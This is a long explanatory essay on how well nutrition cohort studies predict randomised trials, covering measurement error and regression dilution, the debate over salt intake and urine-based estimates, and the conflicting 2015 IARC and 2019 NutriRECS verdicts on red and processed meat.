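Cohort studies and trials also agree when both find no effect. For example, both found that vitamin C does not affect prostate cancer and that vitamin D does not affect breast cancer. Young and Karr collected claims that something works or harms, so they would have had no reason to include these successes for cohort studies.

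The word "agree" can be used so loosely that the same two studies count as both agreeing and disagreeing. A trial of the Mediterranean diet found far less breast cancer among women on the diet, and a cohort study of 335,062 women found slightly less. Stadelmaier and colleagues list this pair among their examples of a benefit that both designs support, but also among the significant disagreements, because the trial's effect was so much larger. According to an earlier paper from the same group, the trial's result was based on 35 cases of breast cancer.

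### From the average to a single claim

To judge whether to believe a particular cohort study, a reader needs to know how far a single pair is likely to stray from the average. For the 54 pairs, the prediction interval, which is the range in which the next result should fall, runs from 0.64 to 1.56.

The width comes from differences between pairs. After allowing for chance error within the studies, Stadelmaier and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of the ratio has a variance of 0.05 between pairs, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. The values two standard deviations either side of zero are 0.64 and 1.56 when converted back to ratios. Adding more pairs would narrow the confidence interval around the average but would not remove the differences between pairs.

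Suppose a new cohort study finds that people who eat a certain food have 10% fewer heart attacks, a relative risk of 0.90. Multiplying 0.90 by the ends of the prediction interval gives a range of 0.58 to 1.40 for a matching trial, or anything from 42% fewer heart attacks to 40% more. For the whole range to fall below 1, the cohort would have to find a relative risk under 0.64, a reduction of more than 36%, and most diet effects are much smaller.

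Some of the scatter comes from problems with the trials. If participants don't follow their assigned diets, or a trial ends too soon, its result will differ from the cohort study's even when the cohort study is right. The interval therefore describes how well a cohort study predicts a trial's result, and we can't use it directly as a measure of how far the cohort study is from the truth.

An average near 1 can also hide a consistent exaggeration in cohort results. In a similar comparison four years earlier, Schwingshackl and colleagues separated the cohorts that found lower risk from the rest. When the cohorts found lower risk, the pooled ratio was 1.12, so the trials found less benefit. When the cohorts found no benefit or some harm, the ratio was 0.89, so the trials tended to find less harm. The trial results were closer to no effect in both groups, and the two errors partly cancelled in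 the overall average. Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, with ratios of 1.10 and 0.88.

Part of this difference comes from selecting favourable results, which usually exaggerates effects. But the cohort studies reported in health news are selected in the same way. At a ratio of 1.10, a 10% reduction in a cohort study corresponds to a 1% reduction in a trial.

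Study quality did not explain the disagreements in the 2025 comparison, at least not in the expected way. The reviewers rated about a quarter of the trials at low risk of bias. They rated no cohort at low risk and more than half at high or very high risk, mostly because the researchers had not adjusted properly for important confounders.

| Trial's risk of bias | Cohort's risk of bias | Pairs | Pooled ratio (95% confidence interval) |
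|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Some concerns | 6 | 1.27 (0.99 to 1.64) |
| Low | High | 10 | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.18) |
| Some concerns | Some concerns | 19 | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.13) |
| Some concerns | High | 13 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.19) |

The best-rated trials disagreed most with the best-rated cohorts. With a ratio of 1.27, a 20% reduction in a cohort would correspond to no benefit in a trial. In the ten pairs that matched a low-risk trial with a high-risk cohort, however, the two designs agreed perfectly on average. Stadelmaier and colleagues suggest that the missing confounders may not have mattered much, or that several biases cancelled out. With six pairs in the first row, chance explains the pattern at least as well. I would not trust badly adjusted cohorts more than well-adjusted ones on this evidence, but the table is evidence against using the ratings to predict which claims will hold up in a trial.

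### Pills, foods and blood levels

Other comparisons have also found that observational studies and trials agree fairly well on average but can differ widely on individual questions. *Concordance Between the Findings of Epidemiological Studies and Randomized Trials in Nutrition* (Moorthy, Chung and Lee, 2013) examined 34 links between a nutrient and a health outcome. Trials and observational studies differed significantly on 12 of them, and on six of those their results pointed in opposite directions.

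How often trials and cohort studies agree depends heavily on how agreement is defined. Beyerbach, Stadelmaier and colleagues (2021) applied two definitions to the same 49 associations in *Evaluating Concordance of Bodies of Evidence from Randomized Controlled Trials, Dietary Intake*. Trials agreed with cohort studies of diet 88% of the time under a lenient test, which requires only that the results do not differ significantly. They agreed 24% of the time under a stricter test, which takes into account whether the confidence intervals lie within a set range. Small, imprecise trials explain much of the difference, since they tend to pass the lenient test and fail the strict one. In the 2024 comparison, only 15 of 79 associations passed a strict test, although the pooled ratio was close to 1, at 1.04.

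The two largest comparisons also grouped their pairs by what the cohort studies and trials had measured. The table gives the pooled ratio, with the prediction interval in brackets.

| Trials tested | Cohorts measured | Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2021 | Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diets | Diets | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.07) | 0.93 (0.62 to 1.39) |
| Pills | Pills | 1.08 (0.95 to 1.23) | 1.07 (0.79 to 1.44) |
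| Pills | Diets | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.75) | 1.05 (0.71 to 1.54) |
| Pills | Blood levels | 1.29 (0.94 to 1.77) | 1.20 (0.90 to 1.60) |

Agreement was worst when trials tested pills and cohort studies measured blood levels. We would expect this if blood levels are often only markers, as they seem to have been for beta-carotene. But the populations often differ too. Trial participants may already get enough of a vitamin, while a cohort will include people who are short of it.

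Comparing pills with food had little effect on the average agreement between cohort studies and trials, but the results for individual pairs scattered widely. In the 2021 data, the excess scatter disappeared when Schwingshackl and colleagues removed pregnancy outcomes and the results for beta-carotene and vitamin A on mortality. They justified removing those two nutrients by noting that trials had shown high doses to be harmful. That is a reasonable explanation, but a forecaster in 1988 could not have excluded beta-carotene for a reason that only the trials revealed. The 2025 comparison excluded all pairs that matched pills with food, so it did not test the inference from vegetables to pills that had failed badly.

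In 2021, the prediction interval for pairs that compared diets with diets was so narrow that a cohort study would have been a good guide to a trial. Three years later, the interval for a partly overlapping set of pairs was about as wide as for other kinds of comparison. Perhaps the earlier pairs happened to involve questions on which cohort studies and trials tend to agree. Few trials have tested single foods, and only four of the 54 pairs in the 2025 study concerned a food group, so we can learn very little from its average about claims for or against particular foods.

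Cohort studies agree with trials about as well in nutrition as in the rest of medicine. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomized controlled trials and cohort*, which covers medical research generally, reports a pooled ratio of 1.04 for 120 pairs, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 1.71. Nutrition researchers have a harder time mainly because they study smaller effects. A 25% error can easily reverse a finding about breakfast cereal, but it matters little in research on smoking and lung cancer.

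### Two answers from one trial

It is unclear from these comparisons why trials and cohorts disagree, because they usually differ in participants, doses and length as well as in randomisation. One trial let researchers remove most of those differences. The Women's Health Initiative, which ran the diet trial described earlier, also randomly assigned 36,282 postmenopausal women to calcium and vitamin D or a placebo for seven years. Unusually, the women could keep taking their own supplements, and more than half did.

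*Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (Bolland, Grey and colleagues, 2015) used this to get two estimates. The randomised estimate compared women assigned to the pills with women assigned to the placebo, including only those who used no supplements of their own. The observational estimate used only the placebo group and compared women who had chosen to take both supplements with women who took neither. The paper counted the two estimates as agreeing if their hazard ratios, which compare rates over time, were within 0.15 of each other.

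Before any adjustment, the estimates agreed with the randomised results for six of eight outcomes, including death, fractures and cancer, but not for heart attacks and strokes. Four methods were then used to adjust for differences between the women, two of which drew on 52 characteristics of each woman. After adjustment, 23 of 32 estimates agreed, a slightly lower proportion than before.

The six agreements are only moderate evidence that cohort studies match trials. Every effect in the study lay between 0.76 and 1.20, so a tolerance of 0.15 is generous. With a tolerance of 0.10, only three of the eight unadjusted estimates agreed. The two analyses also shared a comparison group, which would make their results more similar. Bolland and colleagues also examined a separate cohort that the Women's Health Initiative had recruited from the same areas, and its published results agreed with the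 randomised ones for only four of eight outcomes. Small differences between studies seem to affect agreement even when the researchers, the region and the methods are nearly the same.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The most famous disagreement between cohort studies and a trial is over a drug treatment, hormone therapy after menopause. Observational studies had suggested that women who took hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease than women who did not. The Women's Health Initiative then assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Over about five and a half years, the women on hormones had roughly 24% more heart disease than those on the placebo.

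Confounding may explain the disagreement, since women who took hormones tended to be better off and healthier. The trial and the cohorts also measured different things. The trial measured what happens to women after they start taking hormones, while a typical cohort analysis compares women who are currently taking them, often for years already, with women who never have.

Suppose 10,000 women start taking hormones, and the hormones cause 20 extra heart attacks in the first two years and none later. A trial will count those heart attacks, but a cohort study that recruits women after two years of hormone use will miss them. The cohort study may even find a benefit, because the most vulnerable women have already had heart attacks and died or stopped taking hormones, and those who remain are hardier than the women they are compared with.

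Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts that had suggested a benefit, as if it were the trial. This approach is now known as trial emulation. At each two-yearly questionnaire, they identified the women who would have qualified for the trial and were not taking hormones. They divided these women into those who then started hormones and those who did not, and followed both groups from that point, even if the women later stopped or started treatment. Each questionnaire therefore began a new imitation trial, and they adjusted for measured differences between the groups.

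The large apparent benefit disappeared, with women who started hormones having 0.96 times the heart disease rate of those who did not over the whole follow-up. In the first two years the ratio was 1.42, which suggests early harm, though the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 2.20. Among women who started within ten years of menopause, the ratio was 0.84. Most women in the trial were more than ten years past menopause, so participants' ages may explain some of the remaining gap between 0.96 and the trial's 1.24. None of these estimates differs significantly from no effect, and these figures alone are weak evidence of a benefit in younger women.

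Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result before they started, so their explanation deserves less credit than a prediction would. But most of a 40% to 50% benefit disappeared when they used the data to answer a different question, without anyone measuring a new confounder, so confounding is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Stadelmaier and colleagues describe supporting evidence from other drugs. The RCT DUPLICATE project used healthcare databases to imitate drug trials, and its results were closest to the real ones when it copied the trials' designs closely.

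Trial emulation is harder to apply to food. A woman starts hormone therapy on an identifiable date, when she fills her first prescription, but hardly anyone starts eating vegetables on a particular day. Researchers can look for people whose reported diets change markedly between one questionnaire and the next, but some of those people will have changed their diets because they felt ill, and others will only have filled in the form differently.

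## Salt: when the measurement decides the answer

Most cohort studies of diet rely on people's own accounts of what they eat. Researchers who study salt can measure intake more accurately by testing urine, because about 93% of the sodium people eat leaves the body that way. They still disagree about whether eating little salt is dangerous, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they collected the urine.

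### What people report eating

Large cohorts mostly use food-frequency questionnaires, in which respondents report how often they ate each listed food over the past year. The forms are cheap and cover a long period, but few people can remember how often they ate a particular food months ago. In a 24-hour recall, an interviewer asks about everything the respondent ate the day before. That is easier to remember, but one day may not be typical of the person's diet. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Evaluating the Measurement Error Structure of Self-Report Dietary Assessment Instruments*, recalls have more random error than questionnaires but less systematic error, which pushes answers in a consistent direction.

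The Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition (OPEN) study checked both methods in 484 volunteers in Maryland in 1999 and 2000. The volunteers drank doubly labelled water, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the two rates of loss to calculate how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and from that how much energy the person burns. If the person's weight is steady, they must be eating about as much energy as they burn.

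In the OPEN study, men under-reported their energy intake by up to 14% in recalls and up to 36% on questionnaires, and women by up to 20% and 38%, according to *Enhancing Capacity for Food and Nutrient Intake Assessment in Population Sciences Research*. A man who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day and under-reports by 36% will appear to eat only 1,600. *Validity of Dietary Assessment Methods* (Burrows, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 59 studies that used doubly labelled water, and most of them found significant under-reporting.

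Very few nutrients have a marker good enough for this kind of test. The National Cancer Institute lists markers for energy, protein, potassium and sodium. Nobody can check reports of fibre or saturated fat in the same way, so we don't know whether those reports are more or less accurate.

### Regression dilution

If everyone under-reported by a third, researchers could still tell who ate more than whom. Errors that vary from person to person do more damage. The simplest kind is classical error, in which each measurement equals the person's usual intake plus a random amount that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else about the person. The share of the measured variation that is real is then

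λ = variance of true intake / (variance of true intake + variance of error)

and the observed slope between intake and disease equals the true slope multiplied by λ. Statisticians call this flattening regression dilution.

This happens because people with extreme measurements usually have less extreme true intakes. Suppose that true sodium intake averages 4 g a day and λ is 0.4. People with a measured intake of 6 g are 2 g above the average, but their usual intake is typically only 0.8 g above it, and the rest is chance. People with a measured intake of 2 g typically eat 3.2 g. The two groups appear to differ by 4 g, but their usual intakes typically differ by only 1.6 g.

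If each extra gram truly raises the risk of heart disease by 10%, the high group will have about 16% more heart disease than the low group. A researcher who thinks the groups differ by 4 g will conclude that each gram adds only about 4%. Relative risks multiply, so λ applies to their logarithms, and a true relative risk of 2 is measured as 2^0.4, or about 1.32. The study also needs 1/λ, or 2.5, times as many participants to detect the effect.

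Questionnaires can have a much lower λ than this. *Structure of dietary measurement error*, which uses the OPEN data, concludes that a true relative risk of 2 for protein or total energy would appear as 1.1 or less, which implies a λ of at most about 0.14. Researchers can recover some of the lost effect by studying protein as a share of energy, since a person who forgets a third of everything they ate still reports the right share. The relative risk of 2 would then appear as about 1.3.

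*Understanding Nutritional Epidemiology and Its Role in Policy* (Satija, Yu and colleagues, 2015) defends the field's measurements. It reports that questionnaires typically correlate at 0.4 to 0.7 with better measures, and that researchers can improve on this by repeating the questionnaire, adjusting for energy intake and correcting for the remaining error. Under classical error, λ is the square of the correlation between measured and true intake, so these correlations imply a λ of only 0.16 to 0.49. The correlations may also be too high, because the better measure is usually a food diary, and if someone leaves biscuits out of both the diary and the questionnaire, the two will agree even though both are wrong.

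Satija and colleagues also say an improved form of 24-hour recall agrees reasonably well with doubly labelled water. The correlations they cite are 0.32 for men and 0.25 for women, so recalled energy intake accounts for about a tenth or less of the variation in energy burned.

The usual correction is to divide the observed slope by λ, but this also magnifies any confounding. A spurious 8% excess of deaths, like the one smoking produced in the earlier example, becomes 21% after correction with a λ of 0.4. The National Cancer Institute thinks the errors in self-reported sodium may be too large to correct unless researchers first adjust for energy intake.

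### When some people misreport more than others

Classical error weakens an association but does not reverse it, while errors that differ between groups of people can bias it in either direction. In the Women's Health Initiative, heavier women under-reported more of their energy intake, and the errors also varied with age and with race or ethnicity.

Suppose a cheese has no effect on heart disease, and half of 1,000 slim people and half of 1,000 heavy people eat a lot of it. The slim people report this accurately, but half of the heavy people who eat a lot say they eat little. The reported high eaters are then 500 slim people and 250 heavy people, and the reported low eaters are 500 slim people and 750 heavy people. If 1% of slim people and 2% of heavy people develop heart disease, the rates are 1.33% among reported high eaters and 1.6% among reported low eaters, so the cheese appears to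 reduce the risk of heart disease by a sixth.

If slim people are the ones who don't report the cheese they eat, perhaps because they care more about seeming healthy, the same calculation makes cheese look harmful, with a relative risk of 1.19. Adjusting for body weight would solve the problem in both cases, but researchers can't adjust for a tendency to misreport if they don't know who has it.

### One urine sample or several days

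Urine tests don't depend on memory or honesty. Collecting all of a person's urine for 24 hours gives a good measure of that day's sodium, and several collections on separate days give a fair picture of their usual intake. A single "spot" sample is far more convenient, but it shows only the concentration of sodium, which also depends on how much the person has drunk and when they last ate.

The Prospective Urban Rural Epidemiology (PURE) study took one morning spot urine sample from each of 101,945 people in 17 countries and used a formula to estimate their daily sodium intake (O'Donnell, Mente and colleagues, 2014, *Urinary Sodium and Potassium Excretion, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Events*). The risk of death or serious cardiovascular disease was lowest between 3 and 6 g of sodium a day and higher on either side, forming a J-shaped curve.

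Most people worldwide eat 3 to 6 g of sodium a day (7.5 to 15 g of salt). The World Health Organization (WHO) advises adults to eat less than 2 g of sodium a day. If the J-shaped curve is right and reflects cause and effect, most people have no reason to cut down, and those who follow the advice may harm themselves.

In 2021 another group pooled six American and Dutch cohorts in which every participant had provided at least two 24-hour collections. They found that risk rose steadily with intake from about 2 g to 6 g.

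| | PURE | Six pooled cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101,945 | 10,709 |
| Urine | One morning sample | Two to seven 24-hour collections |
| Typical follow-up | 3.7 years | 8.8 years |
| People with an event | 3,317 (deaths from any cause or major cardiovascular events) | 571 (heart attacks, strokes or operations to reopen or bypass heart arteries) |
| Low intake | 27% higher odds below 3 g than at 4 to 6 g (95% confidence interval 12% to 44%) | Lowest risk in the lowest quarter, who typically excreted 2.2 g |
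| High intake | 15% higher odds at 7 g or more than at 4 to 6 g (2% to 30%) | 60% higher risk in the highest quarter, who typically excreted 4.7 g, than in the lowest (19% to 114%) |

The difference in outcomes does not explain the disagreement, since O'Donnell and colleagues also found a J-shaped curve for cardiovascular events alone.

The pooled cohorts show regression dilution. Each extra gram of sodium was associated with 18% more cardiovascular disease when the researchers used all the collections, but only 10% more when they used one collection per person. On a log scale, the slope from one collection was about 58% of the slope from all of them.

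These cohorts have weaknesses too. They were much smaller than PURE, and over 90% of the participants were white. The Dutch cohort supplied nearly half the participants but showed the weakest association. Sodium also had no clear relationship with the 1,100 deaths from all causes. The researchers suggest that deaths unrelated to the heart diluted the effect, which is plausible because cardiovascular disease caused only 22% of the deaths.

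### What the formula does to the curve

O'Donnell and colleagues used the Kawasaki formula, which gives daily sodium in millimoles (1 g is about 43 millimoles):

estimated sodium = 16.3 × √(sodium concentration / creatinine concentration × predicted daily creatinine)

Muscles release creatinine, a waste product, at a fairly steady rate. Dividing the urine's sodium concentration by its creatinine concentration corrects for dilution, and multiplying by the total creatinine excreted in a day gives an estimate of daily sodium. That total isn't measured, so the formula predicts it from age, sex, height and weight.

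Without the square root and the factor of 16.3, the formula would give a simple estimate of daily sodium. The two versions agree at about 6.1 g of sodium, or 15.5 g of salt. The square root pulls lower and higher estimates towards that value, so a simple estimate of 2.3 g of sodium becomes 3.7 g and one of 9.2 g becomes 7.5 g.

Real data show the same compression. *Formula-led methods using first morning fasting spot urine* (McLean, Song and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a validation study of 116 PURE participants in China, who each gave spot samples and up to two 24-hour collections, and divided them into quarters by measured intake.

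| Quarter | Measured salt (g a day) | Kawasaki estimate (g a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Second | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Third | 17.8 | 15.1 |
| Highest | 24.3 | 16.2 |

Some of this compression would occur with any imperfect estimate, because the extreme quarters include some people whose two days were unusual. But a measured range of more than 14 g has shrunk to 2 g. McLean and colleagues tested three formulas, which placed only about 20% to 38% of participants in the correct quarter, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

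If the formula overestimated low salt intakes and underestimated high ones but kept everyone in the right order, risk would still rise with estimated intake. To produce a J-shaped curve, the formula has to place some high-risk people among those with low estimated intakes.

It could do this through the creatinine prediction. If two men both weigh 80 kg, are 175 cm tall and have identical urine samples, but one is 40 and the other 65, the older man's estimated sodium will be about 9% lower. Older men are also more likely to die. Researchers adjust for age, which should remove most of this error, but the formula also uses body size and sex, and adjustment is rarely perfect.

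Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such adjustment is enough, using spot urine samples from 435,336 people in the UK Biobank cohort. With the Kawasaki formula, cardiovascular disease followed a U-shaped curve, but with two other formulas applied to the same samples, it fell steadily as estimated sodium rose. The researchers then set everyone's sodium concentration to the same value, so that the estimates could differ only because of the formulas' other inputs. Higher estimates still went with less disease under all three formulas, even after adjustment for other risk factors. The estimates evidently reflect aspects of people's health unrelated to the sodium in their urine.

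*Errors in estimating usual sodium intake by the Kawasaki formula* (He, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) compared measured and estimated sodium in the same 2,974 Americans. Each had provided three to seven 24-hour urine collections during earlier trials, and 272 died over a typical follow-up of 24 years. Mortality rose in a straight line with measured sodium, by 12% per gram. When the researchers instead estimated sodium by applying the Kawasaki formula to concentrations from the same urine, the curve looked like a J.

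This is suggestive but statistically weak. The 12% slope narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and the J-shaped curve did not differ significantly from a straight line. In *Errors in application of the Kawasaki formula to estimate sodium intake*, Graudal (2019) disputed both the use of the formula and the interpretation of the results. Kawasaki designed the formula for morning samples, but He and colleagues applied it to concentrations from whole days, so their study tests the formula's arithmetic better than it tests PURE's procedure.

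PURE's supporters make a similar objection to studies of random spot samples, because they consider fasting morning urine more reliable. McLean and colleagues tested fasting morning samples from PURE itself and still found large errors. They could reproduce the original validation study's Kawasaki figures only by introducing mistakes, such as applying the women's equation to the men. Their own standard of comparison was also imperfect, since only 62 of the 116 first collections passed their completeness check. Campbell, He and MacGregor also co-wrote all three critiques of the formula, so these are not independent.

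There is a practical case for spot samples. *Sodium Intake and Incident Atrial Fibrillation in Individuals With Vascular Disease*, which used the Kawasaki formula in a study of 40 countries, argues that 24-hour collections would have been unfeasible on that scale. In an American survey, only about 75% of people completed one, and they differed in age, weight and blood pressure status from those who did not. The paper also notes that the WHO suggests formulas for monitoring populations. This supports using the formulas to track a country's average, where individual errors partly cancel, but not to decide which individuals eat little salt.

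### Does illness lower salt intake?

Low salt intake can also look dangerous because of reverse causation, in which the disease affects the diet. Sick people often eat less, and doctors tell patients with heart trouble to avoid salt.

O'Donnell and colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation. Excluding people who already had cardiovascular disease or cancer barely changed their results, and the higher risk at low intake remained significant after they excluded anyone who had an event in the first two years. But follow-up averaged only 3.7 years, so dropping the first two left less than two years on average. Someone who is slowly becoming frail may eat less for much longer than two years. They accepted that reverse causation might explain part of the result.

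They also calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to remove the excess risk. One that doubled the odds of an event would need to be more than 30 percentage points more common among people with low intake than among those with moderate intake. A single overlooked cause is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the calculation doesn't address the possibility that the formula put the wrong people in the low group. Their biological argument is that the body activates salt-conserving hormones when intake drops below about 3 g a day. That is a reason to take possible harm seriously, but it doesn't show that the hormones cause heart attacks at those intakes.

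Studies with 24-hour collections do not all agree either. *24-h urinary sodium excretion and the risk of adverse outcomes* followed Finnish cohorts after a single collection and found more cardiovascular disease at higher intakes. However, the lowest risk was at about 2.8 to 3.5 g of sodium, not at the lowest intakes. The paper also cites a much-criticised 1995 study by Alderman and colleagues in which people with high blood pressure had more heart attacks if they excreted less sodium.

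According to a 2026 review, *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*, the relationship looks more consistently positive and roughly linear when researchers use repeated 24-hour collections. That is probably the best reading of the evidence for intakes between about 2 and 6 g. The evidence that high intakes are harmful is stronger than the evidence that very low intakes are safe, because PURE and the pooled cohorts agree on the harm and trials show that eating less sodium lowers blood pressure.

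### The salt-substitute trial

A randomised trial doesn't need an accurate measure of each person's intake to show whether a change in diet works. In the Salt Substitute and Stroke Study (SSaSS), which reported in 2021, researchers randomly assigned 600 villages in rural China to continue with ordinary salt or switch to a substitute that was one quarter potassium chloride. The 20,995 participants had a history of stroke or were at least 60 years old with high blood pressure. Over nearly five years, people in the substitute villages had 14% fewer strokes, 13% fewer major cardiovascular events and 12% fewer deaths.

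These results settle that the substitute helps people like the participants. They don't show how much of the benefit came from eating less sodium, because the substitute lowered sodium by about 0.35 g a day and raised potassium by about 0.8 g. The pooled cohorts offer a rough way to divide the credit. In those cohorts, each extra gram of sodium went with 18% more cardiovascular disease and each extra gram of potassium with 18% less. Applied to the changes in the trial, these slopes give a relative risk of

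1.18^(−0.35) × 0.82^0.8 ≈ 0.81

or about 19% fewer events, with potassium responsible for roughly three quarters of the reduction. The trial's 13% (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%) is smaller but compatible. This was not a real forecast, since the trial reported first, and healthy Americans and Dutch people may respond differently from Chinese stroke patients.

Supporters of the J-shaped curve can accept the trial too. O'Donnell and colleagues had also found lower risk among people with more potassium in their urine. SSaSS participants typically began with more than 4 g of sodium a day and ended not far below that, so the trial did not test intakes under 3 g.

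In January 2025 the WHO recommended that adults who use table salt at home consider replacing it with a substitute containing potassium. The recommendation is conditional and excludes children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease, for whom extra potassium can be dangerous. It is based on trials of substitutes, so it does not settle whether 2 g of sodium a day is better than 3 g.

A trial of that question would have to be very large. If cutting sodium by 1 g reduces risk as much as the pooled cohorts suggest, a trial with 80% power would need about 1,150 cardiovascular events. At the rate in those cohorts, it would have to follow about 39,000 healthy people for five years. The participants would also have to keep eating less salt throughout. *No U‐turn on sodium reduction* notes that people have struggled to do this for more than six months unless the food supply changes. If the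 average difference between the groups fell to 0.35 g, as in SSaSS, the trial would need about eight times as many events.

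## Red and processed meat: one body of evidence, opposite verdicts

Differences in urine collection explain much of the disagreement about salt, but researchers who disagree about meat mostly use the same cohort studies and find similar associations in them. Yet in 2015 one panel concluded that processed meat causes cancer, and in 2019 another advised adults to keep eating their current amount.

### The 2015 cancer classification

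In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, brought 22 scientists from ten countries to Lyon to review the evidence. *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat* (Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues, 2015) summarises their conclusions. Red meat means unprocessed meat from mammals, such as beef, pork and lamb. Processed meat means meat preserved by salting, curing, smoking or other methods, such as ham and sausages.

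The group considered more than 800 studies, and the largest body of evidence concerned colorectal (bowel) cancer. This cancer was more common among people who ate more processed meat in 12 of 18 cohort studies, and among people who ate more red meat in 7 of 14. In a pooled analysis of ten cohorts, the risk of colorectal cancer was 18% higher for every 50 g of processed meat eaten daily (95% confidence interval 10% to 28%) and 17% higher for every 100 g of red meat (5% to 31%).

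A majority of the group classified processed meat as "carcinogenic to humans" (IARC's Group 1). They thought such consistent results in different populations made chance, bias and confounding unlikely explanations. They were less sure about red meat because several good studies had found no clear association, so they put it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". Laboratory evidence helped place it that high. In two experiments, for example, volunteers who ate 300 or 420 g of red meat a day had more chemically altered DNA in cells from the bowel lining.

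Consistency is good evidence against chance but weaker evidence against confounding. If people who eat a lot of ham also smoke more and exercise less in most countries, cohorts in those countries will be biased in the same direction. The group also drew support from case-control studies, which compare the past diets of people with and without cancer. Six of the nine informative ones linked processed meat to colorectal cancer. But people who know they have cancer may remember their diets differently. Satija and colleagues note that earlier case-control studies had linked fat to breast cancer and total energy intake to colon cancer, and that large cohort studies confirmed neither link.

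### From 18% to cases per thousand

Tobacco and asbestos are also in Group 1, which led some people to think that ham was as dangerous as cigarettes. In its question-and-answer page *Cancer* (2015), the WHO explained that the groups reflect how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, while risk is the likelihood of that harm at a given exposure. The WHO cited estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco and 600,000 from alcohol.

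To turn a relative risk into a number of cases, we need to know how common the disease is. Suppose that 40 in 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get colorectal cancer at some point in their lives, which is roughly the lifetime risk in rich countries. If 50 g a day raises the risk by 18%, the number among people who eat that much will be

40 × 1.18 ≈ 47 per 1,000

or seven extra cases. The confidence interval of 10% to 28% corresponds to between four and 11 extra cases. An increase of 18% and an increase of 0.7 percentage points are the same result, but the first sounds much more alarming.

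Seven in 1,000 is a small risk for one person, but among a million daily eaters it means about 7,000 cancers. Kurt Straif, who ran the IARC programme, made both points when the classification came out, according to ecancer's *IARC classifies processed meats as carcinogenic*. A doctor advising one patient and a government advising a country could therefore agree on the risk and still give different advice.

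### The 2019 guideline

The second panel belonged to NutriRECS, an international group that set out to write dietary guidelines by the standards of evidence-based medicine. The panel had 14 members from seven countries, including three from outside medicine and health care. In *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption*, Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2019) report that 11 members voted to advise adults to keep eating their current amounts of both kinds of meat. The other three voted for a weak recommendation to eat less.

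The panel considered what would happen if people gave up three servings a week. The table gives cohort-study estimates of how many fewer people per 1,000 would be affected, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column comes from studies of whole diets that contained less red or processed meat.

| Outcome | Less unprocessed red meat | Less processed meat | Diets with less of either |
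|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, over 10.8 years | 6 (4 to 7) | 12 (9 to 16) | 14 (8 to 18) |
| Death from cancer, over a lifetime | 7 (6 to 9) | 8 (6 to 12) | 12 (4 to 18) |

These cohort studies point towards harm, as IARC's did. The panel also had 12 randomised trials with 54,000 participants. These found that diets lower in red meat had little or no effect, but the groups differed only slightly in how much meat they ate. Without concluding that meat is safe, Johnston and colleagues argued that the associations probably did not reflect cause and effect, that eating less meat would bring very little benefit even if they did, and that most people would not think that benefit worth giving up food they enjoy.

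How large the benefit looks depends on how much meat is cut. If a serving is 50 g, three servings a week come to about 21 g a day. At that amount, IARC's 18% increase in risk falls to about 7%, and the seven extra cases of colorectal cancer become three. Cutting three servings a week is realistic for people who eat two to four, as the panel said most people in North America and Western Europe do, but the smaller estimate is a poor guide to the benefit for someone who eats bacon every morning.

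Whether a benefit is "very small" also depends on who is judging. Twelve fewer cases of diabetes per 1,000 people means that about 83 people would have to cut down on processed meat for 11 years to prevent one case. Some people would gladly do that, but the recommendation relies on the panel's inference that most wouldn't, as well as on its judgement about causes. The panel based that inference on 54 articles on attitudes to meat and rated this evidence as low-certainty too, partly because the studies had not asked about the specific health benefits that might persuade people to eat less.

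The panel deliberately took an individual's point of view and left out the environment and animal welfare. Johnston and colleagues accept that policymakers who consider global warming could reasonably try to limit meat consumption.

### Why cohort studies start with a low grade

NutriRECS used GRADE, a system that many medical organisations use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In its traditional form, reviewers start randomised trials at high and observational studies at low. They lower a rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or conflicting results. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, usually at least a doubling or halving of risk, or if risk rises convincingly with dose.

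An 18% increase is far less than a doubling, so evidence of this kind will almost always be rated low or very low. More data of the same kind won't raise the rating. *How to Keep the Balance between Red and Processed Meat Intake* pooled 13 cohort studies of red meat with 305,672 deaths, but under these rules even that much observational evidence starts at low.

The record of nutrition cohorts somewhat supports this strictness. In the comparison of 54 matched pairs described earlier, a trial's relative risk could plausibly be 0.64 to 1.56 times the cohort's, so a cohort result of 1.18 is compatible with a trial result between 0.76 and 1.84. But the trials and cohorts agreed on average, so "low certainty" is no reason to make zero effect the best guess. Someone can consider the evidence poor and still think that processed meat probably causes some cancer.

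Risk rose with the amount of meat people ate, and GRADE allows a panel to raise its rating for that. To decide whether to do so, Johnston and colleagues compared studies of meat with studies of whole diets. They reasoned that if meat were the cause, the associations should be stronger in the studies of meat. They were weaker, as the table above shows, so the panel left the rating unchanged and judged meat unlikely to be a cause.

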